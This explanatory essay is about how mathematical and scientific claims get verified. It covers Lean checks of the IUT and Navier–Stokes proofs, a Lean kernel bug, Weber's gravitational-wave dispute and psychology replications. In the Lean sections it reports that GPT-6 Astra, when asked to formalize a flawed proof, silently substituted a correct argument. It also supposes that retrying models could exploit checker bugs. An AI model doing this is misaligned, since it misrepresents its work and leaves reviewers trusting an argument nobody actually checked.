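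A separate group, Project LANA, began preparing in 2023 to formalize the field behind IUT and then to verify IUT itself. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members. They include Hoshi, a close colleague of Mochizuki's, and Kedlaya, a number theorist who had found the 2018 objection forceful. Two others, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, led an earlier project that used Lean to verify a difficult argument after a challenge from Scholze.

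The group released its interim report on July 17, 2026. According to ZEN University's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members still didn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, and they described two things the papers don't clearly explain.

One question is why two ways of calculating the size of *q* are "tautologically equivalent", as the argument requires. Roughly, Mochizuki can measure *q* directly or through the construction in Theorem 3.11. If the two calculations use differently scaled number lines, they needn't give the same number, which is close to what Scholze and Stix had said.

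The group also doesn't see how Mochizuki matches one of the construction's several possible outputs with the data that the input determines. In the suitcase comparison, this match corresponds to the claim that the book is inside the suitcase. Unless the book is inside, the size of the suitcase doesn't limit the size of the book.

LANA nevertheless suspended judgment on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture. Its members can't yet tell whether the proof has a mathematical gap or they don't understand it deeply enough. Readers faced the same uncertainty in 2012, but by 2026 it concerned two specific questions. LANA plans to state these questions more precisely, keep talking with Mochizuki and eventually translate the questions into Lean.

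Lean can check the disputed step only after somebody has decided what every term means. If Lean rejects a skeptic's version of the step, Mochizuki can answer that the skeptic misstated it. If Lean accepts Mochizuki's version, skeptics can ask whether he has proved its premises. Lean can settle the dispute only if both sides accept the same formal statement of the step, or if somebody formalizes the entire proof without unproved premises.

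Lean can settle a question quickly when nobody disputes the statement, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes how the checkers first made sure that Alpöge had proved the right theorem. They could compare his statement with a definition that experts had already reviewed.

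The abc conjecture is also easy to state in Lean, so anyone with a complete formal proof could have it checked in the same way. But if that proof used a different argument, mathematicians would know that the conjecture is true and still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

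## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without checking the original argument for it. Three researchers say this happened with a proof that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They found places where the written proof and the Lean code differ in what they claim and how they prove it.

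For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid that starts at rest can do so when a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, narrows and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. Finding such a flow is hard, as OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains, because the force must stay smooth. Without that requirement, anyone could write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and define the force as whatever the equations require.

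Groups of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, roughly estimated that formalizing it by hand would have taken people 132,800 hours.

The written proof is 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof "is not written for humans". Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem, called it "a terribly written paper". NPR still reported that few mathematicians think the proof is wrong, because the Lean code compiled, meaning Lean accepted it.

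### A wrong proof that became a right one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, start with a much easier theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and said that neither factor could be negative. When *x* is 0, the original expression equals 1 but this factorization gives −1, so it must be wrong. The correct one comes from grouping the terms:

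*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = *x*²(*x* − 1) − (*x* − 1) = (*x*² − 1)(*x* − 1) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)

The theorem is true because a square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 when *x* is at least −1. When asked to write the incorrect argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

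Whenever an AI model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the stated theorem, it can remove a flaw in the written argument without anyone learning that the flaw was there. Lean doesn't compare the code with the written argument. If a written step is false, a faithful version of it won't compile, so the model can succeed only by departing from that step.

### Four derivatives or five

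The first example from OpenAI's proof is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions of two variables that repeat in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The lemma recovers an unknown pattern from a function *F*, which gives the pattern's rate of change along one slanted direction.

*F* is a sum of waves, each with two whole-number frequencies, *k*₁ and *k*₂. Recovering the pattern requires dividing each wave by (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂, ignoring a constant. The divisor is never zero for the waves in question, but it can be small. For frequencies 5 and −2 it is about 0.071, so the division makes the wave 14 times as large. For 29 and −12 it is about 0.012, and the wave becomes 82 times as large. In general, the enlargement grows no faster than the overall frequency *k*.

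*F* has to be smooth enough for its high-frequency waves to stay small after this enlargement. OpenAI's paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of the recovered pattern using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

A rough count shows why *m* + 4 and *m* + 5 derivatives are both enough. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives of the pattern multiplies them by up to *k*^*m*, and the division multiplies them by up to another *k*, which leaves 1/*k*³. The number of waves with frequency near *k* is roughly proportional to *k*, so they contribute about 1/*k*² in total, and the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is finite. With *m* + 5 derivatives, the contributions shrink even faster. With only *m* + 3, the contributions would be about 1/*k*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

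This count supports the paper's bound, which is slightly stronger than Lean's. The difference also seems harmless, because the functions in the proof have derivatives of every order and the passage that applies the lemma seems to need only a fixed loss of derivatives, not a loss of four. But Lean checked the bound that loses five derivatives, so that check isn't evidence for the bound that loses four.

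### The pressure estimate

OpenAI also had to show that no other solution with the same force and starting point avoids the breakdown. The paper supposes that a second solution exists and proves that *w*, the difference between the two velocities, is zero. The argument works inside a ball of radius *R*, and the effects near the ball's edge have to fade as *R* grows. Estimate (10.19) limits the effect of pressure near the edge.

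Let *B* measure the size of *w* in the ball and *A* measure how sharply *w* varies. Leaving out constants, the two limits are:

| Version | Limit on the pressure effect |
|---|---|
| Written proof | (*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2)/*R* + *B*^(3/4)/*R*^(7/4) |
| Lean code | (*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *B*^(3/4)/*R*^(7/4) |

The last terms agree, but Lean's limit depends on *A* and the paper's doesn't. The paper shows that *B* can't be large unless *A* is, but this doesn't help remove *A* from Lean's limit. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem and covers the rest with a bound on the derivatives of *w*, which introduces *A*.

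Bastounis and colleagues observe in a footnote that once the argument is complete, *w* and the paper's limit are both zero. The pressure effect is then also zero, so the estimate is true. But a reader can't use this to check the paper's reasoning, because the estimate is one of the steps in proving that *w* is zero.

Anyone who can read Lean can confirm the first mismatch by comparing one equation with a few lines of code. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes when the researchers told it which passage concerned them. They still had to check its answers by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

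### Whether a mismatch is a flaw

Bastounis and colleagues claim that the written proof and the Lean proof don't correspond, and they are right about the passages they examined. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch doesn't settle whether the written proof is correct, and they say it needs the same peer review as any other proof.

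Whether the mismatch is a defect depends on the specification, as with memcpy. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page that accompanies the code, says the code contains "formalizations of the results presented in" the papers. If "results" includes every numbered lemma and estimate, the code falls short. If it means only the main theorems, the code can use any valid argument, and the change from four derivatives to five isn't a defect. People who formalize mathematics often change the details. The Fermat formalization, for example, followed a later exposition instead of Wiles's own paper.

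The first reading seems more natural, since the page goes on to state only the main theorems. It would be a mistake to infer from Lean's acceptance of the code that the 166 pages are correct, though NPR gave a similar reason for mathematicians' confidence. The theorem may be true even if a lemma in the paper is false, and other mathematicians may later rely on that lemma.

If a critic claimed that one of the paper's estimates is false, OpenAI couldn't refute the claim by pointing out that the Lean code compiles. Somebody would have to formalize the estimate exactly as written, and a person would have to compare the formal version with the paper's. This may be fairly quick for one estimate, but it would be an enormous job for all 166 pages. A model could write a new paper directly from the Lean code, but people would have to check that translation too.

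### A limit on every translator

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. A textbook might pick an equation involving a number *n* and several unknowns. It could then define *s* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, set *r* = 1/(*s* + 1), and state that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The remark is true of any number *r*, but *r* might not exist. If the equation is *x* + *y* − *n* = 0, then *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 is a solution for every *n*, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution. Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore make *s* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean would accept the remark about a number the textbook never defined.

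A faithful translator would have to know whether *s* exists, which means knowing whether there is an *n* for which no choice of the unknowns solves the equation. For equations with at least nine unknowns, no program can always decide this, even with a device that tells whether any given program halts. The researchers make the problem harder without limit by adding more alternations between "there is" and "for every", as in the theory behind debate. They conclude that faithful translation, in which the translator must always either translate correctly or say that no translation exists, is "harder than any computational problem".

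This theorem has little direct bearing on OpenAI's proof. It rules out a translator that succeeds on every possible text, but doesn't show how hard a particular paper is to translate. A practical translator could also state the existence of *s* as an assumption, or return "don't know". The two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code arise instead because the code uses different arguments from the paper.

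Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean is better evidence of a practical problem. In the spring of 2026, the company reported about 45,000 verified Lean declarations, but it had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined a book in which Meta said it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements. He couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. A wrong statement is worse than a changed argument, because Lean's acceptance then doesn't even show that the intended theorem is true.

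### The statement and the checker

The Lean code can settle whether OpenAI's theorem is true only if it states the right theorem. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan thought an earlier Lean statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was wrong, partly because it gave each solution a time *T* that was a real number (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). If *T* is when the solution ends, the statement doesn't address whether solutions last forever, which is the central question of the problem. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought this kind of error was the most likely way for a Lean proof to fail, but presumed that people had carefully checked OpenAI's statement by then.

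Institutions have more reason to wait than individual mathematicians do. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) bar direct submissions and set conditions a solution must meet before the institute will consider it for the $1 million prize. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money.

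A Lean proof also depends on Lean's checker working correctly. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof, which he produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel dropped parts of certain definitions without checking them, so those parts could contain an invalid expression.

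skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what followed. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that Lean should never accept because every other statement follows from it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. A proof of "False" is an ideal witness, since anyone can run it and nobody can argue that Lean was supposed to accept it.

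Running a second checker didn't fully protect users. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted Kumar's disproof because the version he used had a different bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the kernel bug could be exploited even against Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. In August the developers fixed several more kernel bugs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found one of them with the company's internal models, and nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited another.

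These bugs are only a weak reason to doubt the Navier–Stokes theorem. OpenAI's code uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, which is newer than the releases that fixed them, and its page explains how to check the code with Comparator. A formalizer would be unlikely to trigger the July bug by accident, because doing so required bypassing Lean's usual checks and sending a definition straight to the kernel. An AI model that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code might find a way to do this, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's model did.

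Human reviewers and Claude could both tell that Kumar's disproof was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Anyone who bets that one will survive can collect only if somebody eventually shows that the proof was false.

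## Weber's gravitational waves and the experimenter's regress

Lean's developers could confirm a bug by running a proof of "False" because they knew Lean should reject it. But physicists who build a new kind of detector may not know what it should detect. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) reports that about ten groups tried to repeat his results and none could. Weber replied that their detectors and methods weren't as good as his.

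The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the experiments alone couldn't settle who was right. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thought physicists had rejected Weber's claim for good scientific reasons.

### Two aluminum bars

A passing gravitational wave should slightly stretch and squeeze any object. Weber hung an aluminum cylinder, about five feet long and weighing a ton and a half, from a wire in a vacuum chamber. Like a bell, the bar vibrated most easily at one frequency, about 1,660 cycles per second, so a wave near that frequency would set it ringing. Crystals on the bar's surface turned the vibrations into an electrical signal. According to Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969), Weber could measure changes of 10⁻¹⁴ centimeters in the bar's length, less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

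Heat alone makes such a bar vibrate by about that much, so Weber couldn't tell a wave from noise with one bar. He put a second one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometers away. Heat would disturb the two bars independently, but a wave would reach both at almost the same moment. Over 81 days, Weber counted 17 coincidences, in which both signals rose above a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other.

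To estimate how many coincidences happened by accident, Weber later compared one bar's record with a delayed copy of the other's. Real signals no longer line up after the delay, so the remaining coincidences must be accidental, and any extra ones at zero delay need another explanation. Logan wrote in *Gravitational waves*, a progress report from March 1973, that Weber's original statistical argument contained a very serious error, but that a correct analysis still left more coincidences than chance would produce.

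The waves Weber reported were also far too strong. He estimated that if they came from the center of the galaxy, the source was converting the mass of 1,000 suns into gravitational waves every year. At that rate, as Levine and Garwin (1975) noted in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, much of the galaxy would disappear in about 100 million years, yet it was already about 10 billion years old. This made Weber's claim implausible but did not refute it, because the source might have been closer, short-lived or beaming its waves toward Earth.

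### Silent detectors and Weber's replies

James Levine and Richard Garwin at IBM found no signals in 18 days, and Tony Tyson at Bell Labs found none in three months, according to Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973). Weber had already objected in January 1973 that nobody had repeated his two-bar experiment with similar or better equipment. Other groups had used smaller bars, noisier instruments or different ways of processing the data. (Psychologists often hear the same complaint about failed replications, and some have tested it.)

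Weber had a point, since the first IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector and Tyson's was tuned to 710 cycles per second. But three groups had independently calculated from Weber's published data that his detectors were at least ten times less sensitive than he had reported. If the groups were right, their own detectors were already good enough for a comparison. Logan warned, however, that all such calculations might depend on the kind of signal assumed.

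Even a perfect detector running in 1973 couldn't have shown whether Weber had detected gravitational waves in 1969. Levine (1973) acknowledged this, concluding that either Weber's events weren't gravitational waves or such waves were no longer arriving in similar numbers and strength.

Weber and his critics also analyzed their signals differently. The bar's vibration can be drawn as an arrow whose length gives its strength and whose direction gives its timing. A short wave adds a second arrow. Suppose the bar is already vibrating with a strength of 5 and a wave adds 3. If the arrows point the same way, the total is 8. If they point in opposite directions it is 2, and at right angles it is about 5.8. Weber's method used the strength of the total, so with a threshold of 7 he would notice the wave only if it arrived at the right moment. The other groups subtracted the vibration they expected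 from the one they measured, which gives 3 whenever the wave arrives, apart from noise.

Levine's history, *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975*, calls Weber's method quadratic and the other one linear. Weber admitted that the linear method was better for short pulses. He argued that his own had an advantage because a strong wave could push the signal over the threshold several times while the bar kept ringing, producing several coincidences. Levine answered that this would multiply the noise just as much as the signal. But Weber's method continued to find an excess where the linear one found almost nothing, and he concluded that real gravitational waves must last longer than his critics assumed.

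### Collins's circle

Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and published his argument in *Changing Order* (1985). Feiten's seminar handout, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes its main passages. Collins points out that a detector that finds nothing counts against Weber only if it could have picked up the waves he claimed. The obvious way to test the detector is to see whether it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether such waves are reaching Earth, and physicists need a good detector to find that out.

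Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. If a detector finds nothing, someone who believes in the waves will take that as a sign that the detector is bad, while someone who doesn't will take it as a sign that the detector works.

Collins contrasted this with the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that several laboratories had tried to copy. Building one took skills that people mostly learned from others who had them, so a builder could follow the written instructions and still fail. But the builder would know that the laser had failed, because a working one produces a beam. Everyone agreed beforehand on what a working laser should do, whereas Weber and his critics disagreed about whether a good detector should find anything.

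When Collins asked physicists how they judged each other's experiments, they mentioned the experimenters' honesty and personality, the size of their laboratories, the prestige of their universities and their nationality. He inferred that no set of scientific criteria could establish which results were valid. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, since people may rely on reputation even when scientific criteria are available. A busy physicist might use reputation only to decide whose data to examine first.

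According to Collins, physicists end such a dispute by agreeing on which experiments were competent, and in doing so they also decide whether the phenomenon exists. In Weber's case, he gave much of the credit to a critic he called Q. No single negative result had been decisive, but Q published an unusually forceful attack that made them persuasive together. A member of Q's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signals "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 most physicists had accepted that Weber was wrong.

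Collins claims that the evidence and arguments left room for a different decision, so they can't fully explain the one physicists made. He wasn't claiming that Weber had been right. In a note on his website, he also denies having argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. His book describes scientists as the experts people must turn to about the natural world.

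### Franklin's evidence

Franklin replied to Collins in 1994 and summarized his case in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010). He accepts that physicists had no formal rule for weighing the results, such as a set number of errors that would disqualify an experiment. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which takes his side, calls their decision a reasoned judgment.

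His main evidence is calibration, or giving a detector a known signal to see whether it responds. Levine and Garwin used an electric force to give their bar 100 small pushes at random times, each with three times the bar's average thermal energy. Their usual computer program, which had no information about when the pushes came, found 98 of them. In 27 days of ordinary running in December 1973, the same detector recorded only one pulse clearly above the noise. Since the detector could pick up short pulses of that strength, this result is evidence against frequent pulses during those days.

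Franklin says neither Weber nor critics who used Weber's method could detect such calibration pulses, though Weber wrote in 1977 that his group would notice false signals added to its data. The failure Franklin reports is good evidence that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, as Weber conceded, but it doesn't show which method would be better for a wave of another shape.

Franklin also cites a programming error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found in Weber's analysis. Garwin described it in a December 1974 letter, published with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. The program divided the data into records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second intervals. If one bar's signal crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program counted it as coinciding with the other bar's next crossing, even if that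 came later. Douglass found that this error had created nearly all the supposedly real coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973.

Weber's group confirmed and corrected the error within a week of hearing about it, but the argument over its importance continued. According to Inside Science, at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974, Garwin offered to skip his talk if either Weber or Douglass would stand up and admit they had been wrong. Neither did, so he gave it. Weber maintained that his conclusions had never depended on computer analysis of one series of tapes, since he had other records. In Physics Today in November 1975, Garwin objected that those records were unpublished. Weber responded that he had sent Garwin some of them in 1974. He also claimed that the four-day tape showed an excess of 5.7 standard deviations, far more than chance should produce, and that three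 independent scientists had checked the computing.

Most of the excess Weber first reported from this tape was an artifact of the error. The error can't explain the coincidences of 1969, which came from different data.

Weber had also reported an excess of matching signals, at 2.6 standard deviations, between one of his detectors and Douglass's in Rochester. His group had assumed that both detectors used the same clock time, but one was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other on Greenwich Mean Time. The matching signals were four hours apart, while a gravitational wave would cover the distance in a few thousandths of a second. Weber replied that he had never claimed this as a positive result, and that the corrected data showed an even larger excess.

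An excess that large should occur by chance about once in 200 tries, so this one could have been bad luck. But the mistake had created a useful test. Weber's group had compared two records that couldn't contain the same wave at the same point, and still found roughly what it was looking for.

One possible reason is that the group had chosen its thresholds after seeing the results. Levine tested how much difference this could make by generating two streams of random numbers and dividing them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds per stream and kept the combination that gave the most coincidences at zero delay. This produced an excess of six standard deviations in data that contained no signal. Levine's test doesn't show that Weber had done the same, and in 1976 Weber published data in which an excess appeared at many different thresholds. Franklin notes that nobody bothered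 to answer him.

Garwin's best objection was that the timing of Weber's coincidences was too precise. They fell within a single tenth-of-a-second interval, but the filter in Weber's electronics responded too slowly to time real vibrations that closely. When Levine simulated the equipment, the coincidences spread over several such intervals. The objection applies to anything that might have shaken the bars, including gravitational waves, but it depends on Levine having reconstructed the equipment correctly from Weber's published description.

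### What calibration assumes

Collins answered that calibration works only if the test signal affects the detector in the same way as the real one. An electric pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave acts on the whole bar. One physicist made this objection at the time and tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes how Weber and Joel Sinsky had done something similar in the 1960s, using the gravity of a second vibrating bar. Collins says Weber could have rejected even these tests, because the pull of a nearby moving object is not a gravitational wave. In Collins's view, Weber weakened his position by accepting electrical calibration.

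Collins is right that no calibration can remove this assumption entirely. But someone who rejects it has to suggest how real waves differ from the test pulses, and physicists can often test that suggestion. Weber had proposed that a wave might release energy stored in the bar and so have a much larger effect than expected. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow gave its detector pulses too weak to notice, and in two months none grew large enough to detect. The group also sent five stronger pulses in a row. If the first had released stored energy, the later ones should have produced smaller responses, but they didn't. Drever looked for longer waves too and found none.

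Weber could still have said that real waves differed from Drever's pulses in some further way, but those waves would have had to disturb his bars without disturbing very similar bars elsewhere. In 1974 he cited an excess found by a group in Munich and Frascati, whose detectors closely resembled his. But the group's final report, which Kafka and Schnupp published in 1978, was negative. The group had analyzed its data with both the linear method and a close approximation of Weber's.

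Franklin's case is strongest where it doesn't depend on calibration. A programmer can confirm that Weber's program created false coincidences without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, and anyone can compare two clocks. The regress makes it hard to prove that there were no waves from detectors that found nothing, but Weber's positive evidence could still be checked in ordinary ways. Physicists had good grounds to reject that evidence by 1975, even though they couldn't rule out every kind of wave he might propose. Collins may still be right that it took a forceful critic to make most of them stop looking.

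Weber defended his claim until he died in 2000, according to *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (2016). By then, physicists had turned to interferometers, which use lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) notes that these became far more sensitive than bars and never detected events as large as those Weber reported.

In September 2015, LIGO's two interferometers, in Louisiana and Washington State, detected a much weaker wave from a pair of merging black holes. The signals arrived about seven thousandths of a second apart. Like Weber, the LIGO team estimated accidental coincidences by shifting one detector's record in time against the other's. In earlier runs, a few members had also secretly added false signals to test the team's methods. These tests again assumed that real waves would resemble the false ones, but the team could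 also compare the signal with a detailed prediction, which Weber could not do. General relativity predicts that the wave's frequency and strength rise as two black holes spiral together, and that the wave dies away after they merge. Both detectors recorded that pattern.

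## Failed replications in psychology and the objection that they were done wrongly

Psychologists whose findings fail to replicate often object that the replication was done wrongly, much as Weber told the physicists who couldn't repeat his results that their detectors weren't good enough. In 2020 a large team published a direct test of this objection. They reran ten disputed replications after experts had revised the plans, and on average the revisions made almost no difference to the results.

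The disputed replications came from an earlier project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Its 270 researchers used the original materials when they could get them and asked the original authors to review each plan. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported an effect, only 35 (36 percent) gave a statistically significant result in the same direction when repeated. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time when no effect exists.

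The average effect also fell by half, from 0.40 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. In an experiment comparing two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.40 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group will score higher than a random member of the other about 73 percent of the time. With an effect of 0.20, this falls to about 61 percent, and with no effect it is 50 percent.

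### What a failed replication can mean

A replication can fail even if the original finding was true, though people often take the failure as a claim that the finding was false. The replicators may have missed a real effect by chance. Conditions may have changed, as when a story about a missed voicemail no longer bothers students the way it did in 2008. Or the replicators may have run the experiment badly.

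Bad luck is the easiest of these explanations to quantify. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. If researchers repeat 100 studies of real effects with 80 percent power, about 20 will fail. With 50 percent power, about 50 will. Two failures in a row would happen 4 percent of the time at 80 percent power and 25 percent of the time at 50 percent power, so a second failure is much stronger evidence against bad luck when both studies had high power.

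The Open Science Collaboration calculated that its replications had 92 percent power on average. If every original effect had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. Chance alone could explain so few successes only if the average power had been about 36 percent.

That is possible if the real effects were much smaller than the published ones. A study with 76 participants has about a 91 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37, but only a 41 percent chance of detecting one of 0.20. Published effects tend to be too large because journals mostly publish significant results. With 76 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant study of that size will report more than twice the true value. Replicators who trust the published number will then recruit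 too few people.

### The honeymoon and the Stanford video

In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that the 2015 results were not evidence of a replication crisis. They first tried to estimate how many replications of real effects would fail because laboratories differ. In an earlier project, 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. Gilbert and colleagues treated each laboratory's result as the original and found that the other laboratories' results fell within its margin of error 65.5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 34 of 100 replications would fail even if every original finding were true.

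The project's reply, *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016), pointed out that in about half of those mismatches, the second laboratory had found a larger effect than the first. Only 5 percent of the 2015 replications were clearly stronger than the originals, and 83 percent gave smaller effects. Random differences between laboratories wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern.

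Lakens (2016), an outsider, thought the margin-of-error measure was basically impossible to interpret and that Gilbert's group had misread it. He answered that 42 replications should have failed by chance, but added that the real answer was "We can't know."

Gilbert and colleagues had a better explanation for the lopsided pattern: many replications had departed from the original studies in ways that made success less likely. In one original study, researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of taking leave from work for military service. The replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of taking leave for a honeymoon. Gilbert, King and colleagues noted in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that the replicators had rated their version "extremely similar" to the original.

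That response also described a study in which white Stanford students watched a video of other Stanford students discussing admissions. One speaker made offensive remarks about affirmative action, and viewers looked longer at a Black student if they believed he could hear the remarks. The replicators showed the same video, in English, to students in Amsterdam. They then ran the study in Massachusetts with the references to Stanford edited out and came close to the original result. The 2015 project counted only the failure in Amsterdam.

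Gilbert and colleagues also reported that replications succeeded 59.7 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, but only 15.4 percent when they hadn't. Anderson and colleagues answered that authors with less confidence in their own findings might have been less willing to endorse a replication, and that 18 of the authors counted as not endorsing had never replied. Of the six replications that Gilbert's group had listed as unfaithful, three had changes that the original authors had recommended or endorsed, and a fourth had succeeded.

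Both sides could explain the gap in success rates, and further analysis of the same 100 replications was unlikely to show who was right. Anderson and colleagues suggested revising the plans that the original authors had objected to and repeating those replications.

### Running both versions

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this objection. In 11 of the 2015 replications, the original authors had raised concerns in advance, and the final plan hadn't resolved them. Only one of the 11 had succeeded. The team found enough laboratories to retest ten.

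For each study, researchers reconstructed the 2015 plan and then wrote a revised one that dealt with the original authors' concerns. A journal editor sent the revised plan to those authors or, if they were unavailable or unwilling, to other experts. The researchers made the changes that reviewers considered important, as far as their resources allowed, and began collecting data only after the editor accepted the plan.

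They then ran both the old plan and the revised one, with far more participants than before. If both versions succeeded, the 2015 replications had probably been too small. If only the revised version succeeded, the original authors had probably been right about the design. If both failed, neither small samples nor the faults the experts had identified would explain why the 2015 replications failed.

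Reviewers had to decide what counted as a good replication before anyone knew the result, which avoids much of the experimenter's regress. The organizers had a stake in the outcome, since one of them, Brian Nosek, had led the 2015 project. But they drafted their report before they knew most of the results, and Nosek knew none.

13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The median effect was 0.37 in the original studies and 0.11 in the 2015 replications. The median was 0.04 when researchers reran the old plans and 0.05 when they used the revised ones. With an effect of 0.05, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group only about 53 percent of the time.

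The revisions raised the effect by an average of 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. Even allowing for sampling error, the average improvement was unlikely to be more than about 0.05, a small part of the gap between the original effects and the new ones. Two of the revised plans gave a significant result, and none of the old ones did. If the original studies had measured their effects accurately, about nine of the ten should have succeeded under either plan.

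The retests included four of the six replications that Gilbert's group had listed as unfaithful, as well as the one with the Stanford video.

| Complaint about the 2015 replication | Original effect | 2015 replication | Old plan rerun | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeymoon instead of military service | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Italians instead of Americans in a study of racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
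| People who had never been to college imagined a professor calling on them | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Older children and a smaller screen in a search task | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Stanford video shown in Amsterdam | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

### The exceptions

The honeymoon study is the best case for the original authors. In the revised version, a student comes back from a two-week family visit to learn that a roommate has found someone else to share the apartment. The reviewers hadn't asked for a return to military service, which would have meant little to American students. The roommate scenario produced a significant effect, which was significantly larger than the honeymoon's but only a third of the original. With ten such comparisons, one difference of that size could easily be luck. The researchers had also checked whether each scenario affected participants as intended,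 and the honeymoon had passed.

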